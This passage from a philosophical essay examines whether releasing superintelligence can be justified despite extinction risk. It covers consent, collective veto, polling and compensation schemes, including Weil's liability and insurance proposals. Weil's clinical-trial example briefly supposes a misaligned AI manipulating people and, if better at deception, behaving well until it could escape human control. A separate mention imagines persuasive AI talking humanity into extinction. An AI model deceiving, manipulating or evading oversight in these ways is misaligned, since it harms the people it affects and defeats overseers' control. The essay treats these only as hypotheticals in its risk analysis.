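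This objection is strong if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, because nearly everyone might then gain on average. It is weaker if the alternative is to build it later. An early release helps people who would die during the delay by putting extra risk on people who would have lived to see a safer system. The man in the example gains his 17.5 years because the woman bears more risk. The case is not quite like Transplant, since the company doesn't use her death to save him and she will probably survive. But the gains and losses fall on different people, so the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies. The early release adds nine percentage points to her risk of being killed. If we compare deaths and ignore the years lost, her complaint is stronger than his if being killed counts more than about eleven times as much as being left to die.

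Good odds don't justify imposing a risk on someone without consent, even when that person bears all the risk and receives all the benefit. Suppose a man with heart disease refuses an operation that has a 97% chance of success, because he would rather be sure of a few more months with his family. A surgeon who sedates him and operates anyway wrongs him, even if he lives to ninety. The odds are a reason to recommend the operation, but she still needs his consent to perform it. In a reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the odds can inform it. That is reasonable, but it means the analysis alone can't justify launching superintelligence, especially when most of the people affected have not been asked.

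The analogy also leaves out the patient's children, who live on if he dies in heart surgery. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who can treat a dying grandfather only by operating on his whole family at once, including the healthy children, with the same odds for each person. Few people would think the surgeon may go ahead because the children will die one day too. She would also know the odds from earlier operations, whereas nobody has comparable evidence for the risk from superintelligence or for the 1,400 years.

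### A gamble on everyone and the certain death of most

Disturbingly, the simple model favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, about 7.8 billion, if each of the other 240 million gets 1,400 years of life. The average across everyone is 42 years, more than the 40 expected without the launch. The model covers this case because, as a footnote in Bostrom's paper explains, the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of the population that is expected to die.

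Almost everyone would call that launch monstrous. Yet a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse in one respect, because the launch would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, whereas a catastrophe would leave nobody. Someone who accepts the gamble and cares at all about what comes afterwards seems to have no grounds for rejecting the launch.

A defender can reply that the massacre sacrifices most people for the benefit of a few, while in the gamble everyone lives or dies together. This is a real moral difference, but a model that counts only years of life doesn't capture it, so the defender needs another principle. The obvious candidate is a constraint against killing, which also counts against the gamble.

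The more elaborate versions of the model have the same problem at lower risks. In the last row of its table of delays, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a 21% risk at the best launch date when the starting risk is 50%. That amounts to more than 1.6 billion expected deaths.

### What else people care about

Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction makes a great difference. He argued in 2003 that if future people count, even a very long delay to new technology can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that earlier generations, reasoning as the paper does, would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the paper's perspective is the correct one, only that it may form part of a more plausible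 view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds such disclaimers inadequate because he thinks researchers are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first. This is a little harsh, since the subtitle of the paper he criticizes limits it to "existing people" and its conclusion says it doesn't support any particular policy. But the paper also contains a practical slogan, which policymakers may remember better than the qualifications.

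Häggström's better objection is that the model measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but people who want humanity to continue are not mistaken about their own interests. Bostrom suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours waiting, may roughly cancel out young people's concern for their parents, which favours speed. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. Someone who also cares about people not yet born has a reason to wait that nothing in the model offsets. Launching anyway because she would probably live longer would be paternalistic, and Häggström rejects such paternalism when it carries a high chance of killing everyone.

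Carlsmith similarly judged that the benefits of advanced AI, though serious, do not currently justify the risk of any company developing superintelligence, given how little anyone knows about doing so safely. He would have everyone wait until people understand much better how to make it safe. He therefore leaves companies only the defence that someone else would build it anyway.

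## Whether everyone can consent to a risk that everyone bears

In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient makes the final decision. If she agrees to an operation with a 3% chance of killing her, the surgeon doesn't wrong her even if she dies. If everyone could agree to the risk from advanced AI in the same way, someone who believes in moral constraints on risk would have much less to object to.

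### What consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, medical ethics used to rest on trust in doctors' decisions, and it came to put patients in charge of their own care only during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made voluntary consent essential in medical research. According to the same entry, requiring consent lets a single patient with no medical training overrule many experts.

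Consent is valid only if the person giving it understands what she is agreeing to, is not coerced or manipulated, and can refuse. With AI, the first problem is understanding. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the danger, and has put awareness among the US public at 34%. The question measures what comes to mind, so some people who don't mention AI might recognize the danger if someone described it, but a person who has never connected AI with extinction has not agreed to run the risk.

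Better publicity could change that. People still wouldn't know how large the risk is, since nobody does, but this alone need not make their consent invalid. The first heart transplant patients didn't know their odds either, and they could still consent if their surgeons admitted that the odds were unknown.

A deeper problem is that nobody can opt out of the risk. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing the surgeon's other patients from having theirs. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, counts scale among the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, because medical treatment typically involves only one patient. Someone who refuses AI can stop using it and move to a remote island, but a catastrophe would still kill her. The only way to respect her refusal is not to release the system, which decides the matter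 for everyone else too. And unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, who can leave halfway through, people who consented could not withdraw once a company had released a system that was going to kill everyone.

### A veto for everyone

Häggström reports a dilemma that Hansson raised about extending informed consent from medicine to engineering. Giving every person a veto would make projects that affect many people impossible. But Hansson thinks anything less than a veto should not be called "informed consent", because people would no longer have the right to opt out.

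The first half of the dilemma holds even if people are not stubborn. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 would still refuse. A single refusal would block the project, so giving everyone a veto amounts to a ban, however good the project is.

Häggström fears that such a rule would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich. That is a strong objection to a veto over every project with side effects, but a weaker one to a veto over projects with a serious chance of killing everyone. People have become rich almost entirely through projects such as railways and vaccines, which endangered some people but not everyone at once.

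Even this narrower veto is sometimes too strong. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of killing everyone on Earth. A mission could remove that danger, but has a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe itself. If one man refused to consent, hardly anyone would say that everyone else must therefore face even odds of death. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) defend a similar view of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In *Earned Consent*, they hold that consent is not absolute and that others can override a refusal.

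The asteroid case supports overriding a refusal in an emergency, so an AI developer who appeals to it would have to show that there is one. The developer's system, like the asteroid mission, could save people who will otherwise die. But blocking the mission leaves everyone facing a sudden catastrophe that nothing else can prevent, while blocking an AI release leaves them with the risks of ordinary life, which a later and safer system might still reduce.

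The philosopher Jukka Varelius has proposed a compromise that keeps individual vetoes for some collective decisions and, for the rest, gives each person power in proportion to what she has at stake. A family living below a planned dam would have more say than a distant household that wants the electricity. Everyone would die in an AI catastrophe, so the proposal comes close to giving each person one vote on whether to take the risk, and people who are outvoted still cannot opt out.

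Hansson also objects that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a ready-made proposal when they should be helping to shape the alternatives. This matters a good deal for AI, because whoever frames the question can strongly influence the answer. A woman might agree to the release of a system if the only alternative were never to build it, but refuse if she could have a safer one in ten years.

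### The precedent of geoengineering

Häggström suggests that the closest analogy in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong gives two reasons for seeking consent. It can give political legitimacy to a decision or the institution that makes it, and it can justify imposing a risk of harm on a particular person. Wong concentrates on legitimacy. An answer to that question may not satisfy a deontologist, because a constraint against killing is mainly about what one may do to each person.

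Wong considers three models of consent. Explicit consent means that people actually and directly agree. Implied consent, also called tacit consent, is consent that others infer from what a person does. Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under specified conditions.

Nobody could ask everyone on Earth to consent explicitly to geoengineering, it is implausible that they would all agree, and people who do not exist yet cannot answer. Wong observes that researchers still tend to treat explicit consent as the proper standard. He traces this to a belief in participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in deliberating about it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied with less than explicit consent, so Wong thinks nobody should insist on it without defending participatory democracy.

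He is probably right about legitimacy. But people can want explicit consent to a risk of death for reasons unrelated to politics. A surgeon, for example, needs her patient's actual agreement whatever their views on democracy.

### Consent by using the products

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and one might say that they have thereby accepted the risks. In 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument, that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He replied that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying there, if he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

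Hume's passenger could at least leave the ship by jumping overboard, but users of AI cannot escape the danger by giving up the product. Their continued use therefore doesn't show that they accept the danger. A student who asks a chatbot to check her essay has at most accepted the risks of that chatbot, not those of whatever the company builds next. She also can't consent for her grandmother, who has never used a chatbot.

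Wong discusses another version of the argument, in which people's acceptance of one technology shows that they accept others of similar risk. Roughly one American in 9,000 dies on the roads each year, and most Americans still drive. If driving showed what risk they accept in general, that risk would be about 0.01% a year. Hubinger's estimate is over 1% a year, some ninety times higher. So even by this argument, driving would not show that Americans accept the danger if it is anything like as large as he thinks.

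Inferring the public's consent to a technology from the risks people already accept would be doubtful even if the risks were equally large. Wong objects that this method requires an objective way to tell whether two technologies are equally risky, and that nobody has one where the probabilities are unknown. The method also assumes that people apply the same values in every part of life. A commuter who accepts a small chance of dying on her way to work may not accept the same chance that her children and everyone else will die. Wong adds that the method would favour rule by experts, who could infer the public's consent from their own tables without asking anyone.

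### What people would agree to

Hospital staff treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want to live, because they can't ask her and she can't wait. Most people who would bear the risk from AI could be asked and could wait.

Wong cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who doubted that hypothetical consent has any force. In Dworkin's example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, but that doesn't give anyone the right to buy it for $100 on Wednesday. A defender can reply that hypothetical consent matters when the imagined conditions are fair and the people in them are well informed. But Wong points out that the fairness of the conditions then seems to provide the justification, and one could appeal to it without mentioning consent. In that case, arguing that everyone would accept the gamble if they thought clearly amounts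 to arguing that the gamble is reasonable.

People also differ in how they feel about risk. Suppose two women each have 40 years left to live, and a successful AI release would give each of them 20 more. The first cares only about her expected lifespan, so she would accept up to a 33% chance of dying now. The second would accept no more than a 1% chance for the sake of extra years in old age. Neither has made a mistake. Patients refuse operations at far better odds than the first woman would take, and doctors respect their refusals.

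If hypothetical consent means that each person would agree, the most cautious reasonable person sets the limit, 1% in this example. A developer could propose an average attitude to risk instead, but then the second woman would not have consented, even hypothetically. The developer could also call her attitude unreasonable. That would be fair if she refused a risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>, since anyone who refused risks that small could never leave the house, but it is not fair at 1%.

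People also disagree about what would make the gamble worth winning. Wong notes that geoengineering could change the conditions of human life so much that judging it requires a full idea of a good life and a good society, and reasonable people hold incompatible ideas of both. This applies at least as much to a technology that might let people live for a thousand years. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that research on human extinction has relied on beliefs that few people share, including that there is value in becoming more than human. They cite a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey is old, and it covered neither extinction researchers as a group nor AI developers. Still, people who long to live for a thousand years will find it easy to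 assume that everyone else would risk death for the same chance.

### Which public could decide

Despite Hansson's dilemma, Häggström thinks companies need collective consent, given through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He sees no such elections at present. He also thinks voters have a claim to decide about AI apart from the danger of extinction, because even AI that never killed anyone would disrupt every part of the labour market.

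Wong describes a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer that would not require a direct vote. They consider a decision about geoengineering legitimate if the political institutions that make it are themselves legitimate, represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

No existing institution represents everyone whom AI affects. A vote in the United States could bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk, and it is hard to see how a majority of them could consent for people in Nigeria or Indonesia. An international treaty would do better, although many of the governments that signed it would never have won a free election. Wong considers matching the form of consent to the political beliefs of the people affected, but he recognizes that differences in values make international agreement on one political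 ideal unlikely. That difficulty applies to AI because it affects people all over the world.

The condition about moral rights is harder to meet. Democracies impose some risks on people who voted against them. A man who opposed a new airport has to live under the flight path, and most people think this can be fair. His added risk is tiny, he gains from other decisions that went against his neighbours, and he can campaign to close the airport. If a gamble that risked extinction failed, its opponents could not campaign to reverse the result. And if people have a right not to be put at serious risk of death, a decision that violates that right fails the condition however many people voted for it.

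Reasonable people might disagree about whether the highest acceptable risk is one in a million or one in ten million, and a vote would be a fairer way to decide than leaving the choice to a chief executive. But it would be wrong for a majority to impose a 10% risk of death on a minority by shooting at them with a revolver that has one bullet in its ten chambers, and the majority wouldn't gain the right to do so by taking the same risk itself.

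Someone would also have to decide for children, since nearly a third of the world's people are under 18. Parents can consent to an operation on a child, but only for the child's good, and they may not risk her life to lengthen their own. Children generally have the most to gain from waiting for a safer system, so a mother might have reason to vote for speed on her own behalf and for delay on her daughter's.

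Future people can't vote or appoint anyone. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate over whether later generations consent, or can be presumed to consent, to genetic changes they would inherit is deeply confused, and that informed consent provides no reason to restrict making such changes. If he is right, the missing consent of future people is no objection to releasing an AI system, nor can a developer claim that they would have agreed. Their interests can still count, and a legislature could appoint trustees to defend those interests, but doing so would not obtain their consent.

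### Whether a consent rule would forbid having children

A strict rule about consent seems to condemn having children, which nearly everyone accepts. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, observes that most contractualist and rights-based theories forbid imposing serious harm on someone without her consent. Everyone who is born will suffer and die, and nobody agreed to it beforehand. People who never exist have no rights, so staying childless violates no one's rights. Seana Shiffrin and others have used this argument against having children. D'Alessandro worries that an AI system taught such a rule might try to stop people from reproducing.

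Some philosophers accept that having children is wrong. Most people will think it more likely that the rule is too strict, and a developer could then ask why it should apply to AI companies.

One possible reply is to weaken the rule. D'Alessandro suggests that a harm might count only twice as much as a benefit of the same size, in which case having children might be permissible. But a critic of AI developers would then have to accept much higher risks from AI. Suppose again that people have 40 years left and that AI would add 20. If a year lost through killing counts twice as much as a year gained, the highest permissible risk is 20%, compared with 0.5% if it counts a hundred times as much.

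A better reply is that parents do not increase a child's risk of harm by conceiving her, because before conception there is no one to put at risk. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's view, developed in response to the paralysis argument, that if an act does not increase anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A company that releases a dangerous system, by contrast, increases the risk to people who already exist.

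Parents also can't ask a child for consent before she exists, whereas the company could ask the eight billion people now alive. A rule that requires consent only from people who can give or refuse it, and who would otherwise be left alone, permits having children and still applies to AI. The rule doesn't cover babies, who can't give or refuse consent, but parents and doctors already have a duty to act in a baby's interest, and exposing her to a serious risk for other people's benefit would break that duty.

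In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asked what would be wrong with human extinction on Scanlon's theory, and found no obvious objection if it were voluntary. D'Alessandro points out that a very persuasive AI system could then talk humanity into dying out without wronging anyone. D'Alessandro thinks this could still be a tragedy, and that it is hard to say where skilful persuasion turns into manipulation. If voters took much of their advice from AI products, it would be similarly hard to say whether their consent in a public vote on AI was manipulated, and manipulated consent is not valid.

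### What people say they accept

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition is enough by itself, so even if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely, the ban would stay until the public also supported building it.

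Public buy-in is much weaker than consent, since a large majority could provide it while a billion people objected. It is closer to the democratic approval that Häggström wants. The one-sentence statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree or how anyone would find out whether it does. But requiring buy-in puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence, because the public would not have to do anything to keep the ban in place.

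The institute also commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. This fits Häggström's impression that a silent majority in Western countries wants to slow down. However, the figure combines people who would never accept the technology with people who would accept it once it was safe, and it doesn't show what chance of extinction either group would consider safe.

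Other results look more like indifference. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves only about 2% who did both.

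We can't infer that a quarter of voters accept the risk. A voter can rank the cost of living and health care first and still refuse to let a company risk his life. He may think his vote won't affect AI, or he may have answered the question about extinction without much thought.

Even if pollsters asked people directly how much risk they would accept, the answers would not amount to consent. Respondents would be describing their attitudes, and few would think they were giving a company permission to do anything. They would also be speaking only for themselves. A sample of 3,000 can show fairly accurately how many people in a country would agree, but the people outside the sample still haven't consented. Similarly, a hospital can't operate on a patient without her consent just because most people with her condition agreed to the operation. Polls are better evidence against consent than for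 it, because a company can't claim that everyone has accepted the risk if a large share of people say they object.

Carlsmith thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose a risk of this kind on every living human, and he supports efforts to prevent this. He objects to companies having such power at all, even if they would use it carefully. Public ownership would only partly address the concern about consent, because a government answers at most to its own citizens.

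Carlsmith still joined Anthropic. He would like every company to wait, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the world as it is. Someone can consistently work for a company while wanting governments to limit its power. But his main reason for joining is that working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and people don't consent to a risk just because it is expected to improve their prospects, as the patient who refuses a promising operation shows. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

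## Whether the risk can be compensated

The owner of a parked car never agreed to have it dented, but she has little left to complain about once the driver has paid for the repair. A developer that can't get everyone's consent might hope to pay people for the risk instead.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks whether others may cross it without her consent if they compensate her. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves her no worse off than if they had not crossed it.

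### Unfair terms and fear

Nozick objects to a general rule of crossing people's boundaries first and paying later, partly because the terms would be unfair. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to lay a pipe under a woman's garden, and she would accept $200 or more. If the company has to ask, they will probably agree on a price in between. If it may dig first, it owes her only full compensation, the $200 that leaves her no worse off, and it keeps the rest of the gain. Nozick calls the price they would have negotiated "market compensation", and thinks the best way to discover it is to let people negotiate. An AI developer expects to gain a great deal from its system, so a rule of full compensation would favour it in the same way.

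Nozick's other main objection is about fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month jumping at noises. Even if attackers had to pay their victims for this fear, nobody would pay the people who were afraid but were never attacked. Nozick would therefore prohibit frightening acts and punish people who commit them.

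Fear is a weak basis for objecting to AI, because a serious risk need not frighten anyone. The sleeping stranger isn't afraid of the revolver, and a developer could prevent fear by keeping its estimates secret. Nozick doesn't rely on fear alone, since he thinks others may stop a man who decides whom to punish by reading tea leaves, even if the man does it only once every ten years, too rarely to cause general alarm.

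On Nozick's account, compensation can replace consent only when getting consent is impossible or very expensive, for example because nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be. Asking eight billion people would be expensive, but Nozick excludes cases where consent is missing because the victim refuses, and polls suggest that many people would refuse. He also points out that a rule permitting injuries in return for compensation does not permit injuries that nobody can compensate, and death seems to be one of these.

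### Stopping people who might do no harm

When an act risks crossing someone's boundary, others could prohibit it, permit it if the person pays anyone he harms, or permit it if he pays everyone he endangers. Nozick finds it hard to choose. Paying only the victims is much simpler, but some people who take risks could never afford to pay. Stopping all of them would restrict many people who would never have hurt anyone, while letting them go ahead would leave the people they did hurt without full compensation.

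He answers that people may prohibit a sufficiently dangerous act but must sometimes compensate the person they stop. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident. If others forbid him to drive, they put him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so they should help pay for his taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but dangerous process when it has other ways to make a profit.

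An AI developer is like the manufacturer. If a government stops it from releasing a dangerous system, it can still sell safer ones, as its competitors do. Under Nozick's principle, the public need not compensate the developer for lost profits.

Nozick admits that he has not worked out the details of this principle. Rabinowitz (1978), in the doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution to the problem of risky acts "radically mistaken". Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's wider argument for a minimal state fails at every step. But one can reject Nozick's theory of the state and still accept his points about unfair terms and about injuries that nobody can compensate for.

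### Paying for the harm afterwards

In the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Endörfer argues that a society that permits risky but useful activities must compensate the people they injure. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when a piece of a passing plane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate someone for losing an arm. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each victim, or they could pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million and nothing more to anyone.

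Both schemes cost about $5 million and are worth 50 cents to each person on average. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects, so they seem to have no reason to prefer the first scheme. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents had settled the matter.

One of several replies Endörfer considers is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man anyway. If this duty covers only a trip to hospital, it is still callous to leave Jeb with just that. If it requires enough help to compensate him for his arm, then ex post contractualists, who give full weight to an injury that somebody can be expected to suffer, could also permit flying. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage over theirs.

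Another reply is that people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance than the 50 cents. Endörfer answers that a larger payment in advance, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, which is an absurd way to avoid paying $5 million to ten victims. But the total cost doesn't give the ex ante view a reason to reject the larger payments. If many people shared the cost, each might pay too little extra to have a strong complaint, and contractualists don't add small complaints together.

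This is a good argument for compensating people after smaller AI disasters. If an AI system that controls medical equipment injures a few patients, the company can pay them, and it shouldn't be able to refuse because it once gave every patient a small discount. But compensation doesn't make every risk permissible. Endörfer notes that nobody may fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at another person's legs, even if he pays in full for the wound.

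Nobody can pay compensation after extinction, because the company, its insurers, the victims and their heirs would all be dead or gone. For ordinary deaths, Nozick describes a partial solution. Suppose the law makes a company pay $10 million to the estate of anyone its product kills, and the product gives each person a one-in-100,000 chance of death. A woman can't enjoy the money after she dies, but she could sell her claim to an investor today for up to $100. If everyone would die together, the claim is worthless, because the investor would die before he could collect.

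Endörfer's own view, a form of ex post contractualism, would prohibit an activity that is almost certain to kill someone, unless banning it would lead to more deaths. It gives much less guidance about an activity with a 1% chance of killing everyone, since that activity will probably kill nobody.

### Paying for the risk beforehand

When compensation for death is impossible, Nozick suggests that the next best arrangement might be to pay everyone who bears the risk, whether or not it harms them. Employers do something like this when they pay higher wages for dangerous jobs.

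Governments use such wages, among other evidence, to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the price of a small risk scaled up to one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for 2024 sets it at $13.7 million. At that value, if 100,000 people each bear a one-in-100,000 risk of death, a fair price is about $137 each, or $13.7 million for the one death expected among them.

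At that rate, compensation for a 1% risk of death is $137,000 per person. For eight billion people, the total is about $1,100 trillion, roughly nine times what the world produces in a year. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The company would need more than 15,000 years of that revenue to compensate everyone for a single 1% risk. If it gave away one year's revenue, everyone would get about $9, enough to compensate them for a risk of death of about one in 1.6 million.

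The official figure is American, and people in poorer countries generally accept less money for the same risk. Even if the average were a tenth as high, compensation would total about $110 trillion. Paying people less for the same risk because they are poor would also be unfair.

There are better reasons to doubt the figure, and most suggest it is too low for AI. A builder who accepts $137 for a one-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept $13.7 million for certain death, so at some point the price must rise faster than the risk. A 1% risk is a thousand times larger than the one he accepts. The builder also chose his job, while people who wanted more money for the risk went elsewhere. A developer that imposes a risk on everyone has to pay enough to satisfy those people too. The builder's price also covers only his own death, while an AI catastrophe would kill his family too.

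A company also couldn't simply hand over the money. Giving everyone $137,000 at once would mostly raise prices, because the total would equal nine years' worth of the world's goods, and people can't buy that much in one year. The sum is better understood as a measure of how much a system would have to improve each person's life to make up for the risk.

### Liability and insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay even though nobody can sue them over extinction. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under American negligence law, a victim normally has to prove that the company failed to take an established precaution. For example, a court considers whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil would instead make AI developers liable for the harm they cause however careful they were, as the law already does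 for people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

That would still not be enough for the largest disasters. If courts valued each life at $13.7 million, an accident that killed about 5,100 people would use up $70 billion. A bankrupt company has no financial reason to care how many more people die. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also by Weil, most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

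Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the company nor the developer wanted this. The system is misaligned, and one better at deception might have behaved well until it could escape human control. Weil's proposal would make the developer pay for both the injuries and the much larger risk they reveal.

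The plan works only if near misses are far more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, Weil says, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. With only ten, the damages would probably not make developers take the most extreme risks seriously. If a company and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion in one case, damages from 1,000 near misses would cover a harm of $100 trillion. At $13.7 million per life, the death of everyone would be a harm of about $110,000 trillion, so covering it would take about 1.1 million near misses for each catastrophe. Smaller damages could still make companies more careful, but they would fall far short of covering the whole risk.

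Another weakness, which Weil grants in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore have companies pay more for the kinds of accident whose prevention would do more to make a catastrophe less likely. But courts would then have to estimate both this effect and the size of the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can yet estimate the risk of extinction.

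Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February. If courts and insurers were still functioning after a disaster, this insurance would ensure that there was money for the victims. An insurer with billions at stake would also want to examine a system before its release. But insurers set premiums by what they expect to pay out, and they would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so the premium would not reflect that risk.

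Some experts on AI policy think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly. That is plausible for moderate disasters, where a company can expect to pay for most of the harm it does. For extinction, Weil accepts that governments may have to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

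Even if punitive damages worked perfectly, they would not compensate most of the people at risk. In the clinical trial, the money would normally go to the injured patients, although everyone else was in danger too. This is not a flaw in Weil's plan, because his main aim is to deter companies. But someone who believes in constraints and thinks people deserve payment for being put at risk would need the damages to go somewhere else, such as a public fund.

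### Benefits that nobody agreed to

Companies could also share what they earn. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. This answers Nozick's complaint about unfair terms fairly well, because the company would no longer keep nearly all the gain. It is much weaker as compensation for risk. The clause pays out only if the gamble succeeds, and if a company gave away $1 trillion a year, each person would receive $125, enough to compensate for an annual risk of about one in 110,000 at the American rate.

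A developer can reply that profits would be a small part of the benefits of AI. World output is roughly $14,000 a person a year, so if AI doubled it and everyone shared the gains equally, each person would gain $137,000 in about ten years, not counting cures or a longer life. The benefits could therefore compensate for a 1% risk, at least for people who live to receive them.

But many of these benefits would not count as compensation. A customer pays for an AI product, so only the value she gets beyond the price could compensate her for the risk. Benefits that a safer system would bring a few years later do not count either. Some people would also get very little. Nozick makes a similar point about letting people impose everyday risks on each other. Children who die from those risks never gain anything comparable to what the adults gained by imposing them.

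Suppose a system really would leave everyone better off on average. Nozick imagines someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands money for them. He has no right to collect, even if the books are good and the residents have nothing better to spend the money on. A developer that releases a dangerous system and points to its benefits is doing much the same, except that it imposes a risk instead of demanding money. The benefits matter to whether the release leaves people worse off, but they do not show that people accepted the risk in exchange, because people had no chance to refuse it.
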